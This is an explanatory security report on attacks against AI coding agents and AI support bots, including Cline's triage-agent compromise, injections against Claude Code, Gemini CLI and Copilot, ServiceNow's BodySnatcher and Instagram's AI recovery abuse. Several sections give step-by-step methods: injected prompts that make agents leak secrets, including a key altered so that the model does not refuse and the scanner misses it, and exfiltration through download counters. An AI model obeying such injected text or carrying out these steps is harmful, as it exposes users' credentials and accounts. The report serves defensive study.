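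The trial version's tokens could also publish ordinary releases. Cline published its editor extensions on the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, which tie a token to a publisher rather than to one extension. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, Cline published the trial and ordinary versions of its command-line tool as the same package. Cline told Khan that its release process required a maintainer's approval, but someone with a stolen token could publish directly to the registry without it.

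### The unauthorized release

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and tried to reach Cline three more times, but got no substantive answer. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the triage workflow within 30 minutes and started replacing its credentials. The next day, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working tokens for npm and OpenVSX, and he passed the warning on. On 11 February, Cline replied that it had revoked every publishing token.

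Cline had deleted the wrong npm token. Its *Post-mortem* explains that staff had checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page didn't list the exposed one. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool.

The release contained one added instruction, which installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on the computer of anyone who installed Cline. The security company StepSecurity detected the release 14 minutes after it appeared, according to *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026). Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and marked the tampered one as withdrawn at 11:30, about eight hours after its release.

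The Hacker News (2026) reports that StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time. The number of affected people may be lower, since automated systems also download packages. Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day.

This was a real attack, but it did little damage. OpenClaw is legitimate software, and Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs pointed out that the release installed it without starting its background service. Cline says that nobody accessed or took user data. It compared the tampered package with the previous release and found that the main program was byte-for-byte identical. It also checked every release since 21 December on all its distribution channels and found no other unauthorized version. Cline was investigating itself, but anyone with both packages can repeat the comparison.

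### What is known about the attacker

Someone attacked Cline's triage agent before Khan published anything. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) describes a deleted issue from 28 January, which Bargury recovered from a public archive of GitHub activity. The issue's title contained an injection copied from Khan's tests. Khan confirmed to Bargury that his test repository had been public until recently, so the attacker probably found the method there. The issue came from an account whose name imitated GitHub's automation. Khan says the account isn't his. In an update quoted by the AI Incident Database, he also says he did no overt testing on Cline's real repository.

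Khan had also seen odd failures in Cline's nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February. They matched the traces left by a cache-poisoning tool he had written and published, so somebody probably tampered with the cache.

The link between the January issue and the February release is an inference. The dates fit, and Bargury is confident that the same person did both, but the attacker had deleted the program that the issue installed, and Bargury could not recover it. Khan writes only that the publisher was "presumably" the person who had exploited the flaw. According to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen.

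The motive is even less certain. Bargury believes the attacker was a bug bounty hunter, someone who looks for security flaws for rewards. A day before the attack on Cline, the same account had tried to break into a repository that the software company New Relic had set up for researchers to attack. The harmless addition to Cline's package also looks more like a demonstration than a crime. Even so, whoever published the package put software on users' computers without asking them or Cline.

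### An earlier tampered release: Amazon Q

In July 2025, an attacker got malicious code into version 1.84.0 of Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant for VS Code. The attacker used an overly permissive GitHub token in the project's build configuration and did not have to trick an agent to do so. Amazon's pipeline then automatically included the code in the official release.

The code was meant to prompt the AI assistant on the user's computer to delete files and cloud resources. According to Amazon's security bulletin, a syntax error stopped the code from working, and no customer's systems changed. Amazon replaced the release with version 1.85.0.

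Attackers used prompt injection to get into Cline's build pipeline, and the tampered package then used an ordinary installation command. In the Amazon attack, they got in through an ordinary mistake with a token and put the malicious prompt in the package. A filter on incoming issues could have helped Cline but would not have helped Amazon.

### Comment and Control

The security company Aikido had described the general pattern before Khan, under the name PromptPwnd, with examples from real workflows. In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University, Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong, showed that this kind of attack worked against agents from three large vendors. Guan's post, republished by ThreatCluster as *Comment And Control* (2026), describes attacks that use GitHub both to send instructions to the agent and to return stolen secrets to the attacker.

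| Agent | Entry point | Way out | Secrets exposed | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | Title of a pull request | Comment on the pull request, or the job's log | Anthropic key and GitHub token | $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | Title of an issue and comments on it | Public comment on the issue | Gemini key | $1,337 |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | Hidden text in an issue that a maintainer assigns to Copilot | File in a pull request that Copilot opens | GitHub token, personal access token and two Copilot credentials | $500 |

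The vendors paid for the reports but issued no CVE numbers or public advisories, according to Claw Times, which cites The Register. A company that relies on the CVE catalogue to learn about flaws would have missed all three. The researchers demonstrated the attacks but do not report that criminals have used them.

These attacks vary in how easily an outsider could use them. The attack on Anthropic's review tool arrives in a pull request. By default, GitHub withholds a project's secrets from jobs triggered by outsiders' pull requests, so an outsider needs a project that has overridden this setting. The Copilot attack needs a maintainer's help, but the request looks harmless to the maintainer because GitHub's page doesn't display the hidden text.

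Copilot had the most protection. GitHub removed secrets from the environment of the commands the agent ran, scanned its changes for credentials before publishing them, and blocked connections to unapproved websites. But the secrets remained in other programs on the same machine, where Copilot could read them. The scanner checks for familiar patterns, so it missed secrets that the agent had converted into another form. The firewall had to allow connections to GitHub itself, because Copilot has to send code there. GitHub at first closed the report as a known issue. After Guan showed that the product was designed to prevent such leaks, GitHub reopened the report and called the problem an "architectural limitation" that it was looking for ways to restrict.

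Anthropic rated the attack on its tool 9.4 out of 10 for severity and replied that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". The company blocked the command that Guan had used and added warnings to the documentation. Guan objected that another common command would reveal the same secrets, and argues that maintainers should list the few tools an agent may use instead of trying to ban the dangerous ones.

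A flaw that Microsoft reported on 29 April supports him. Claude Code Action could run commands in a sandbox with the secrets removed, but its file-reading tool worked outside that sandbox. Microsoft's researchers used an injected prompt to make Claude read the Anthropic key from the runner's environment. They presented the task as a compliance review and had the model alter the key, so the model did not refuse and GitHub's scanner did not stop the leak. Anthropic blocked access to the sensitive files on 5 May.

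### A permission check that trusted any app

Cline had chosen to let everyone start its agent. By default, Claude Code Action responds only to people with permission to change the project's code. RyotaK (2026), in *Poisoning Claude Code*, found that it also responded to any GitHub App. An app is a program with its own identity on GitHub, such as a bot that updates libraries. Anyone can register an app, and an app can open issues in any public repository, but the check let apps through on the assumption that a maintainer had installed any app active in the repository.

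1. The attacker registers an app and uses it to open an issue that contains an injection.
2. The Action accepts the app as trusted, and Claude reads the issue. In the test, the text looked like an error message, and Claude ran the attacker's commands in an attempt to recover from the error.
3. Claude reads the runner's environment variables and writes them into the issue, where the attacker can see them.
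4. The variables include credentials with which the job can get signed proof of its identity from GitHub. The attacker obtains this proof and exchanges it at Anthropic's server for a token that can change the project's code.

Anthropic used a similar workflow in the repository where it develops Claude Code Action. An attacker could therefore have altered the Action itself, and the altered version would have spread to the projects that use it. RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later. RyotaK published the details on 1 June, after several rounds of related fixes.

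Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues had spread a second problem by letting anyone start the agent. The documentation called this setting risky but suggested that it was acceptable for a job that could only edit issues. RyotaK disagrees, because even this job needs an Anthropic key, and permission to edit issues can also be used to attack other workflows. An attacker who steals a token with that permission can wait for a maintainer to open an issue that asks Claude for help, then change the text before Claude reads it. A second workflow that has permission to change code would then treat the attacker's text as the maintainer's.

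Many projects copied the example. Cline's triage agent used the same setting, and RyotaK cites the attack on Cline as a case where attackers exploited a similar mistake. The report mentions no attacks that used the flawed check on apps.

Anthropic has changed the Action to ignore issues and comments edited after the workflow starts. It rated RyotaK's findings 7.8 and paid $4,800 for them. The security company CodeAnt AI later found another timing error, described in *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run*. The Action was supposed to ignore text written after a trusted person approved a job, but it could take the approval time from an event triggered by someone with fewer permissions. Anthropic rated this flaw 7.5.

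RyotaK has reported around 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system and run commands. Given these bypasses, he advises against letting outsiders start the agent, even for a job with few permissions.

### Flaws in the vendors' default settings

In August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex at the Black Hat conference. Witts (2026) explains in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that Meged had tested each vendor's agent in the vendor's own repository with default settings, so that nobody could blame a customer's careless setup. The vendors had fixed the flaws by the time he presented them.

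Meged found three flaws in Claude Code's GitHub Action, finding each new one after Anthropic had fixed the last. Anthropic's software ran every command through 23 checks, but the checks treated one Git option as harmless text when Git would read it as the path of a program to run. After Anthropic removed the agent's command-line access, Meged leaked secrets through read commands that needed no approval.

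The last of the three, CVE-2026-54316, could leak secrets through a public download counter. Claude Code could open any page on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, without asking permission, even if the maintainers had restricted its tools. Anyone can publish files there, and Hugging Face counts requests for certain files as downloads. According to Anthropic's advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an attacker could publish a set of files and use an injection to make Claude Code request some of them in a pattern that spelled out a secret. The attacker could then read the secret from the download counts.

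This is the same permitted-domain problem as in EchoLeak, except that the attacker saw only how often someone had fetched each file. The flaw affected versions from 0.2.54 until 2.1.163, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026). Wiz's *CVE-2026-54316* lists scores of 9.1 under CVSS 3.1 and 6.0 under CVSS 4.0, so a company that fixes only critical flaws might leave this one unfixed if it reads the second score.

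CVE-2026-12537 affected Google's Gemini CLI. A pipeline has nobody to answer whether the workspace folder should be trusted, so Gemini CLI trusted it automatically, according to Google's own advisory, copied in Corgea's *Gemini CLI*. It then loaded settings and environment variables from the project. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) reports that an attacker who could put a malicious settings file in that folder could run code on the machine before Gemini's sandbox started.

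Google changed how Gemini CLI decides whether to trust a folder in unattended runs, and warned that the change could break existing workflows. GitLab's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) dates Google's advisory to 24 April, but the CVE record was not published until 24 June. The flaw scored 10.0 under CVSS 4.0 and 7.8 under CVSS 3. CISA's entry in MITRE's *CVE-2026-12537* lists no exploitation, but CISA made that entry on the day the record was published.

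OpenAI's workflow ran Codex twice in the same folder, with more permissions on the second run. An attacker could use the first run to write instructions into AGENTS.md, a rule file for coding agents, and the second run would follow them as trusted guidance. OpenAI now protects its own repository by running the two stages as isolated jobs. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports the researchers' warning that other organizations with multi-stage agents may still have the same flaw.

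## How can an attacker get a support system to treat them as another user?

RyotaK's attack on Claude Code Action worked because the software treated an outsider's app as trusted. Support chatbots can make the same mistake with people. A chat message does not prove who wrote it, yet the chatbot may have to open the writer's records or change their password. In two recent cases, the first demonstrated by researchers and the second exploited by criminals, a support system treated a stranger as one of its users.

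### BodySnatcher

BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420) let a stranger who knew an administrator's email address create a second administrator account on a company's ServiceNow system. *Agentic AI security vulnerability*, by Aaron Costello of AppOmni, explains how the attack worked.

Many employees ask for help without opening ServiceNow, by messaging its chatbot, Virtual Agent, from Slack or Microsoft Teams. An interface called the Virtual Agent API passes the messages along. To show that a message comes from a genuine connection, the program that delivers it presents a fixed secret, which works like a password. ServiceNow identifies the sender by matching their identity on the outside platform to a ServiceNow account, a step called account linking. Everything in the conversation then happens with that account's permissions, so a wrong link gives one person another person's permissions.

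ServiceNow added several connections of this kind so that outside AI agents could communicate with its own. The connections came with the same secret in every customer's system. They also linked a sender to an account as soon as the sender gave the account's email address, without requiring a password or a second proof of identity.

The remaining weakness was in Virtual Agent, which handles tasks such as filing a ticket through fixed workflows called topics. One topic, which customers could not open in ServiceNow's design tool, started AI agents. It was meant for requests from outside agents, which arrived through a separate interface that required a login. That interface only converted each request to Virtual Agent's format and queued it, so an attacker could reach the topic without the login by sending a message in that format directly to the Virtual Agent API.

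| Weakness | What an attacker could do with it alone |
|---|---|
| One secret for all customers | Send messages to any customer's chatbot, but only as an unknown outsider |
| An email address as proof of identity | Nothing, without a secret that made the chatbot accept the message |
| A hidden topic that starts agents | Start agents, but only with the permissions the attacker already had |

An attacker who combined the secret with the email linking could impersonate anyone in a chat. Costello considered even this a fairly small risk. The attacker could pose as an administrator, have the chat transferred to human support staff and ask for a new account. But ServiceNow sent the replies to a preset address that the attacker did not control, so the attacker could not read or answer the staff's questions. The hidden topic made the impersonation dangerous because an agent could carry out the request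 without a human.

1. Costello sent a message with the shared secret and an administrator's email address. ServiceNow linked the conversation to the administrator's account.
2. The message called up the hidden topic and named the agent to start. Costello chose an example agent that ServiceNow supplied to every customer, under the same identifier everywhere. It could create records in any table of the database.
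3. He asked the agent to create a user and give that user the administrator role. Both tasks had to go into one message, because he could not see the replies and so would not have learned the new user's identifier.
4. The agent paused before each change to ask for confirmation. Costello could not see the questions, but he waited a few seconds each time and sent his approval.
5. He set a password for the new account through the ordinary "forgot password" page and logged in as an administrator.

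Costello had earlier recommended human approval as a defence against agents that recruit other agents. The approval step was on here, but it did not stop the attack because the software sent the approval request to the attacker, who was posing as the administrator. The real administrator's login protections did not help either, since Costello never logged in as that person. A company could have required all new accounts to use its central login system, but AppOmni points out that an attacker could have told the agent to allow direct logins or to create an interface that needed no login.

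The flaw affected versions 5.0.24 to 5.1.17 and 5.2.0 to 5.2.18 of Now Assist AI Agents, and versions up to 3.15.1 and 4.0.0 to 4.0.3 of the Virtual Agent API. The first fixed versions were 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 for the agents, and 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 for the API. ServiceNow's own entry, published by the CVE Program, starts the affected range at 5.0.26 instead of 5.0.24.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. ServiceNow fixed it on 30 October and emailed its customers the same day, but the details did not become public until January 2026. According to CyberScoop, the October update reached most of the systems ServiceNow hosts, and the company has no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw before then. Customers who run the software themselves had to install the update, and the company's statement about exploitation does not cover what happened on their systems afterwards.

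ServiceNow replaced the shared secret and removed the powerful example agent. Costello calls these "point-in-time fixes" because a customer can build a new connection or agent with the same faults. He advises companies to demand a second proof of identity whenever they link accounts. He warns that the script that makes the link must also carry out this check, because changing the setting alone is not enough. He also recommends switching off unused agents, because the hidden topic could start any active agent, even one that nobody had made available in a chat.

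AppOmni, which sells protection for ServiceNow's agents, calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. An attacker could have done great damage with it, but it has no known victims. The flaw in Meta's recovery tool gave attackers much less power over each victim, but they used it on thousands of people.

### Instagram's recovery tool

In March 2026 Meta introduced an AI support assistant that could reset passwords on Instagram and Facebook. People locked out of their accounts had long complained that they could not reach a human. Meta credits its automated support with a 30% increase over a year in the number of users in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts.

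Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, describes a bug in the account recovery tool High Touch Support. A person who was locked out could ask the tool to email them a password reset link. The tool should have compared the address they gave with the one on file and refused if the two differed, but the bug caused it to send links to addresses that had never belonged to the account. Anyone who received such a link could choose a new password.

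Hackers shared videos of the procedure on the messaging service Telegram. Krebs on Security (2026) and a news report quoted by Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Meta’s AI Chatbot*, describe these steps:

1. The attacker connects through a VPN, a service that can disguise a user's location, to appear to be near the target's home.
2. The attacker requests a password reset and opens a chat with the support assistant.
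3. In the chat, the attacker gives the target's username and asks the assistant to link a new email address, which is the attacker's own.
4. Instagram sends a one-time code to that address, and the attacker copies the code into the chat.
5. A button for resetting the password appears, and the attacker takes over the account.

The one-time code proves only that the attacker can read their own email. To verify the account's owner, the system would have to send the code to an address the owner had registered earlier. The video seems genuine on this point. The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot* reports that TechCrunch checked the public mailbox shown in the video and confirmed that the code had arrived.

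Attackers needed the VPN because the assistant apparently relied on a person's location when deciding whether to help, according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers*. Location is weak evidence of identity, especially for a public figure whose home town is well known, though it can reveal a clumsy attacker. Meta had advertised the system as protection against this kind of theft. In a March blog post, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it said the AI could recognize a takeover by combining signs such as a new location and a changed password.

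The victims included the cosmetics retailer Sephora, the most senior enlisted member of the US Space Force, and Jane Wong, a security researcher who once worked at Meta. Intruders also posted pro-Iranian images on the Obama White House's old account. Meta confirms the intrusion but disputes that the intruders used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Other attackers wanted short usernames, which collectors buy. The hackers behind one video claimed to have taken names worth more than half a million dollars.

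### 20,225 people or 34,000 accounts?

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists a total of 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine. The entry gives 17 April 2026 as the start of the breach and 31 May as the date it was discovered.

In a letter to Nebraska, Meta explained why its count of 37 people in the state is an upper bound. It included everyone whose password had been reset through the tool, who did not use two-factor login, and whose account an unauthorized person had probably entered. Some of these people may have used the tool as intended, to reset their own passwords, and Meta could not distinguish them from the victims with certainty. The total for all states presumably uses the same definition.

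The bound applies only to the period and method that Meta investigated. Quartz (2026), citing 404 Media, reported that Telegram users were already discussing the flaw in March, so attacks may have begun before 17 April. On 2 June, the day after Meta said it had fixed the problem, more people reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram groups claimed that the method still worked. Some of these reports may have been false alarms. Android Authority noted that Meta was by then sending reset notices and asking some owners security questions at login, which a worried owner could easily mistake for an attack.

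The higher figure comes from internal Meta documents seen by The New York Times. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) reports that roughly 34,000 accounts were affected, of which 20,000 were breached and more than 3,500 had their usernames changed. The 20,000 breached accounts match the number Meta gave to Maine, so the two figures are consistent. Isaac and Tan do not explain what happened to the other 14,000. Two-factor login may have kept the attackers out of many of them, but this is a guess.

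Some headlines soon dropped this distinction. GigaLaw's *Hackers Exploit Instagram Bug to Change Passwords for 34,000 Accounts* describes the affected accounts as having had their passwords changed. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) describes them as exposed, though the article gives both numbers. GigaLaw also says the hackers found the bug in March, while the syndicated copy of the Times article gives May in the text and March in a photo caption.

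Two-factor login requires a second proof of identity after the password, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. According to Meta, attackers could still reset the password on an account with this protection, but they could not log in with the new one. The hackers also said that their method failed against such accounts. According to Krebs on Security, even codes sent by text message, the weakest form of two-factor login, would probably have stopped them.

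Malwarebytes' *Meta's AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) reports that attackers also defeated a stricter identity check, apparently with fake videos made from the victims' own Instagram pictures. Meta's letter does not mention such videos, which alone would not give an attacker a code from the owner's phone.

Meta says it does not know what personal information, if any, the intruders looked at. They could have read private messages, contact details and dates of birth. In some cases, they could also have accessed a victim's linked Facebook or Threads account.

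### Did anyone trick the chatbot?

Meta said in its letter that the tool "functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in "a separate code path", meaning another part of the software. Meta spokesman Andy Stone told The New York Times that internal checks had failed and that the AI agent was not the cause.

Much of the press instead reported that attackers had tricked Meta's chatbot. Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* describes attackers who talked it into giving them access, and cites experts who classed this as prompt injection. Ian Goldin, a researcher at the network company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that chatbots are as vulnerable to persuasion as human support staff. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026), from this week in security, reports that hackers repeatedly tricked the chatbot, but also quotes Meta's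 statement that the error was elsewhere.

Meta's explanation, that a check was missing, better accounts for how little the attackers had to say. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reproduces the request shown in the video. The short, polite message names an account and a new email address and asks the assistant to link them. The attacker lied about owning the account but did not invent an emergency, claim any authority or try to override the assistant's rules. A web form with the same missing check would have been just as easy to abuse.

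Willison (2026) likewise thinks the attack hardly qualifies as prompt injection. The attacker made a user's request in the place meant for such requests, and asked for a service the tool was built to provide. Willison blames Meta for connecting a chatbot to a process that could hand over an account in one conversation.

According to Meta's letter, a person told the tool where to send a reset link. The video described in the press also shows the attacker asking the assistant to add an address to someone else's account, and the assistant agreeing after being given only a username. Meta declined to give Reuters more details, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model had been told to refuse such requests or could know that the address was new. Even if the bug was outside the model, Meta had decided to let a chat with an unidentified person start a password reset. Brian Westnedge of the security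 company Red Sift told Reuters that the model had "privileged actions without privileged access controls". His criticism is compatible with Meta's explanation, because the missing comparison of addresses was one such control.

The remedy depends on which explanation is accepted. Schneier argues that Meta can block this tactic but not the many others like it, and that language models are not trustworthy enough for account recovery. He is right if the model decides who gets access, since nobody can list every persuasive message in advance. But if an ordinary program sent recovery links only to registered addresses, the attacker would not receive one, whatever the model's output. The chatbot could still take requests, because it would not decide whether to grant them.

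A system that accepts only registered email addresses cannot help people who need account recovery but have lost access to their old address. They would have to prove their identity in another way, and a weak alternative would give attackers a new way to get into accounts.

### What Meta did next

Meta switched off the tool on 31 May, the day it discovered the attacks, and cancelled all unused reset links. It also required the owners of all potentially affected accounts to prove their identity before logging in again. In the letter of 5 June, Meta promised to repair the address check before relaunching the tool. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), addressed to users and dated 12 June, attributes the incident to a bug in "our account recovery system" and says the company has fixed it. The notice does not mention AI.

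The internal documents described by Isaac and Tan show that Meta made few other changes at first. It paused one experiment, a chat for people who had forgotten their Instagram password, but left its other AI support products running. Meta also told the attorneys general that it was reviewing similar recovery procedures across its platforms.

The Daily Hodl (2026) reports that several law firms had announced class-action investigations by 10 June. These are a preliminary step before any lawsuit. There appears to be no public report of a lawsuit over this breach or of a relaunch of the tool.

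In January 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed claims by Facebook users whose accounts had been hacked, because they had not identified a promise in Meta's terms of service that the company had broken. He allowed them to try again, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Claims in Hacked Facebook Account Class Lawsuit* (2026). Instagram users who sue can point to a specific check that Meta admits was missing, but they may still have to show that Meta had a duty to perform it.

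### An identity that nobody checked

| | ServiceNow | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker supplied | An administrator's email address and the shared secret | The target's username and the attacker's own email address |
| What the system failed to check | Whether the sender was the owner of that email address | Whether the email address belonged to that account |
| What the attacker gained | An AI agent working with an administrator's permissions | A new password for the target's account |
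| Effect of two-factor login | None, because the chat never asked for it | It kept the attacker from logging in |
| Status | Demonstrated | Exploited |

In both cases, the attacker named an account in the conversation, and the software treated that as proof of ownership. An email address or username can identify an account, but it cannot prove that the person giving it is the owner, because colleagues, customers and followers know it too.

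The payroll agent that told Ben his manager's salary failed at authorization, whereas ServiceNow and Instagram failed at authentication. A permission check cannot make up for failed authentication. ServiceNow's agent took only actions that an administrator is allowed to take, so a stricter check of the administrator's permissions would not have blocked them.

A model that was harder to manipulate would not have stopped BodySnatcher either, because ServiceNow had linked the attacker to the administrator's account before any agent read the request, and an administrator could legitimately make that request. If Meta's account of the bug is correct, such a model would not have helped at Instagram, where the software that sent the links should have made the comparison.

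Two-factor login protected accounts at Instagram but not at ServiceNow because it was applied at different points. Instagram asked for the second factor at login, after the password reset, so it still stopped an attacker whom the recovery tool had let through. ServiceNow's customers could require it on the normal login page, but the chat connection gave access to the same accounts without going through that page. A company that lets people act on their accounts by chat therefore needs a check there too. The same applies to email and phone, where a sender's address or a caller's voice can be forged.

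## How can forged emails and phone calls fool a support agent?

Inti De Ceukelaire, a Belgian security researcher, spent a few weekends testing how support agents decide who is contacting them by email, chat or phone, and earned more than $50,000 in bounties. He presented the results at DEF CON 34, and *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes them.

Ayoub and De Ceukelaire do not name the companies tested, or say when each flaw was reported or how much each one earned. They give the outcome of only one report, which the makers of Google's Chrome browser declined to act on. The bounties suggest that companies accepted some of the findings, but outsiders cannot tell which ones, or whether the flaws still exist. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire mention no criminal use, so the findings count as demonstrated rather than as known attacks. Their publisher, Intigriti,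 runs bug bounty programmes and gains from interest in such flaws.

### How email proves its sender

An email has two sender addresses. The reader sees the From address, which the sender can fill in freely. Mail servers use a separate envelope address when they deliver the message, and the reader normally never sees it. Herr and Levine (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, set out the current standard for checking senders, which combines three methods:

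- **SPF:** The owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) publishes a list of servers that may send its mail. The receiving server looks up the domain in the envelope address and checks whether the message came from a listed server.
- **DKIM:** The sending server adds a cryptographic signature that names a domain. The receiving server verifies the signature with a key that the domain's owner has published.
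- **DMARC:** The receiving server compares the domain that passed SPF or DKIM with the one in the From address. The two must match or belong to the same organization.

Without DMARC, an attacker can pass SPF and DKIM using their own domain while the From address shows the victim's domain. Even a DMARC pass validates only the domain. If a customer uses a large email provider, a pass shows that the provider authorized the message, and the company has to trust the provider to stop its other users from writing as that customer.

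Some of the chatbots De Ceukelaire tested did not properly check the From address. He could write as the victim, ask for account data and cc his own address. The chatbot's reply then went to both the victim and De Ceukelaire. A DMARC check would have caught the forgery. If the company had sent replies only to the address on file, he would have received nothing even when a forgery got through.

Attackers could abuse help-desk email in this way before language models answered it. In 2024 a 15-year-old researcher who publishes as daniel found a similar flaw in Zendesk, a widely used help-desk product. Each support ticket had its own email address containing a sequential ticket number. If he forged an email to that address from the customer who opened the ticket and copied himself in, Zendesk added him to the conversation and showed him its whole history. The service that screens reports for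 Zendesk initially rejected his because the bounty programme didn't cover forged email. Zendesk confirmed a fix on 2 July 2024.

### When two programs read the same address differently

A company that checks every sender can still help the wrong person if the program that verifies senders and the one that looks up accounts read the message differently. One of De Ceukelaire's techniques uses an email with two From addresses. The mail server approves the message based on the attacker's own domain, the agent looks up the account for the other address, and the reply goes to the attacker.

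According to Herr and Levine, DMARC cannot validate a message in the normal way when the From field contains more than one domain, and the receiving server has to recognize the message as a possible threat. Repeating the From line breaks the email standard. Listing several addresses on one line is valid, but most messages that do so are abusive or unwanted, so a company loses little by refusing them. Refusing all messages with more than one From address would stop this attack, as would using the same address for the check, the lookup and the reply.

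Another technique hides a second address inside the first. Email addresses may contain comments in parentheses, which mail servers ignore.

1. The attacker gives the agent their own address, with a comment that contains the victim's address. The comment also includes characters that have a special meaning in web requests.
2. The mail server drops the comment and delivers to the attacker, who can therefore pass a test of whether they own the address.
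3. The agent copies the full text, comment included, into a web request to the company's customer database.
4. The database's interface doesn't recognize email comments. It reads the special characters as the start of a second entry and finds two addresses in the request.
5. It uses the victim's address and returns the victim's profile to the attacker.

Each program followed its own rules. The agent should have reduced the address to its plain form before using it, and encoded it so that the database could read it only as a single value. A safer design would, after verification, use an account number from the company's own records instead of the typed address.

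Heyes (2024), in *Splitting the email atom*, had already shown how widespread such disagreements were in software without agents. He used specially encoded addresses to make GitHub confirm that he owned addresses at Microsoft and Mozilla. Some companies open their internal websites to anyone whose GitHub account has a confirmed address at the company's domain, so an attacker could have used this method to get in. Heyes found related flaws in Zendesk and GitLab, and both companies and GitHub had fixed the flaws by 9 May 2024. He concludes that a company should never grant access based on an email domain alone.

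### Turning a company's mailbox against its customers

Many chatbots offer to email users a transcript. An attacker can fill the chat with a phishing message and have the transcript sent to somebody else. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire write that most security teams consider this a minor issue. In one case, however, the chatbot also answered emails and accepted a forged From address. De Ceukelaire emailed it from the victim's forged address and, with a simple prompt, got it to send the victim a phishing message from the company's support address.

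The victim's mail server has no reason to reject a message like this, because it really comes from the company. The company has to prevent such messages by verifying incoming senders, sending transcripts only to addresses the user has confirmed, and limiting what a stranger can make the agent write.

An attacker can use a customer's out-of-office reply to send the agent a genuine email from that customer. The attacker forges a message from the company's support address to a customer who is on holiday, and puts an instruction in the subject line, such as a request to transfer money. The customer's mail server automatically replies to the support address and repeats the subject. The agent receives a properly signed email from the customer and may treat the subject line as the customer's request.

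A sender check at the company cannot catch this, because the customer's server did send the reply. The customer's server could have stopped the first message if the company had published a strict DMARC policy for its domain, though receiving servers may ignore such policies. The company can also have its agent ignore automatic replies, and require customers to log in and confirm before it moves money.

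### One-time codes and the Ticket Trick

Companies often use their support address to open accounts with other services, so password resets and login codes arrive among the customers' emails. An agent that reads the inbox can leak those resets and codes.

1. The attacker sends the support inbox an email that appears to come from a social network. It tells the agent, in harmless-sounding words, what to do with the next message from that sender.
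2. The attacker asks the social network to reset the password of the company's account. The network sends a genuine code to the support inbox.
3. The agent remembers the earlier instruction and opens a web address that contains the code. The attacker reads the code from the name lookup and takes over the account.

Checking the sender would have exposed the first email. If that failed, restricting which websites the agent may contact would have kept the code inside the company. The simplest defense would be for the company to register its outside accounts with an address that the agent does not read. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire use X as their example but do not report taking over a company's account there.

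They also describe a variant aimed at individuals. When someone used Chrome's built-in assistant to reply to an email, hidden text in that email could influence the assistant and cause a code to reach the attacker. Chrome's team marked this report "Won't Fix". The code would not leak this way if the assistant ignored text the user cannot see and could not choose where a reply goes.

The attack on the shared inbox derives from the Ticket Trick, which De Ceukelaire published in 2017. At the time, anyone with an email address at a company's domain could often join its internal Slack workspace. Slack sent a confirmation link to the address, assuming that only employees could read mail there.

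GitLab, which hosts software projects, gave its users email addresses at its own domain so that they could file bug reports by email. De Ceukelaire signed up for GitLab's internal Slack with one of these addresses, and the confirmation link appeared among his project's bug reports. At the video company Vimeo, he opened a help-desk account with the address Slack used to send confirmations, and the help desk didn't check that he owned it. He then signed up for Slack with Vimeo's support address. Slack's confirmation email became a ticket in his help-desk account, where he could read it.

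SecurityWeek's *Internal Communications of Many Firms Exposed by Helpdesk Flaws* reports that De Ceukelaire got into dozens of organizations and thought hundreds might be vulnerable. The Next Web's *This hacker gained access to hundreds of companies through their helpdesk* (2017) gives the larger number as fact in its headline. He told The Next Web that he had found no sign of anyone using the method before him.

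GitLab made its Slack workspace invitation-only. Slack began sending confirmations from unpredictable addresses, so that nobody could register the sender's address in advance. De Ceukelaire also recommended a separate domain for addresses that outsiders can use. The Vimeo version of the attack would have failed if the help desk had confirmed that users owned the addresses they gave.

That last repair worked only for Slack's own emails. By 2024, people could also log in to Slack with an Apple account, and Apple sent its codes from a predictable address. Daniel opened Apple accounts using companies' support addresses, read the codes through the Zendesk flaw, and entered the companies' Slack workspaces. He reports that he repeated this at hundreds of companies and earned more than $50,000 in bounties from them, but nothing from Zendesk. As part of its fix, Zendesk held back Apple's verification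 emails.

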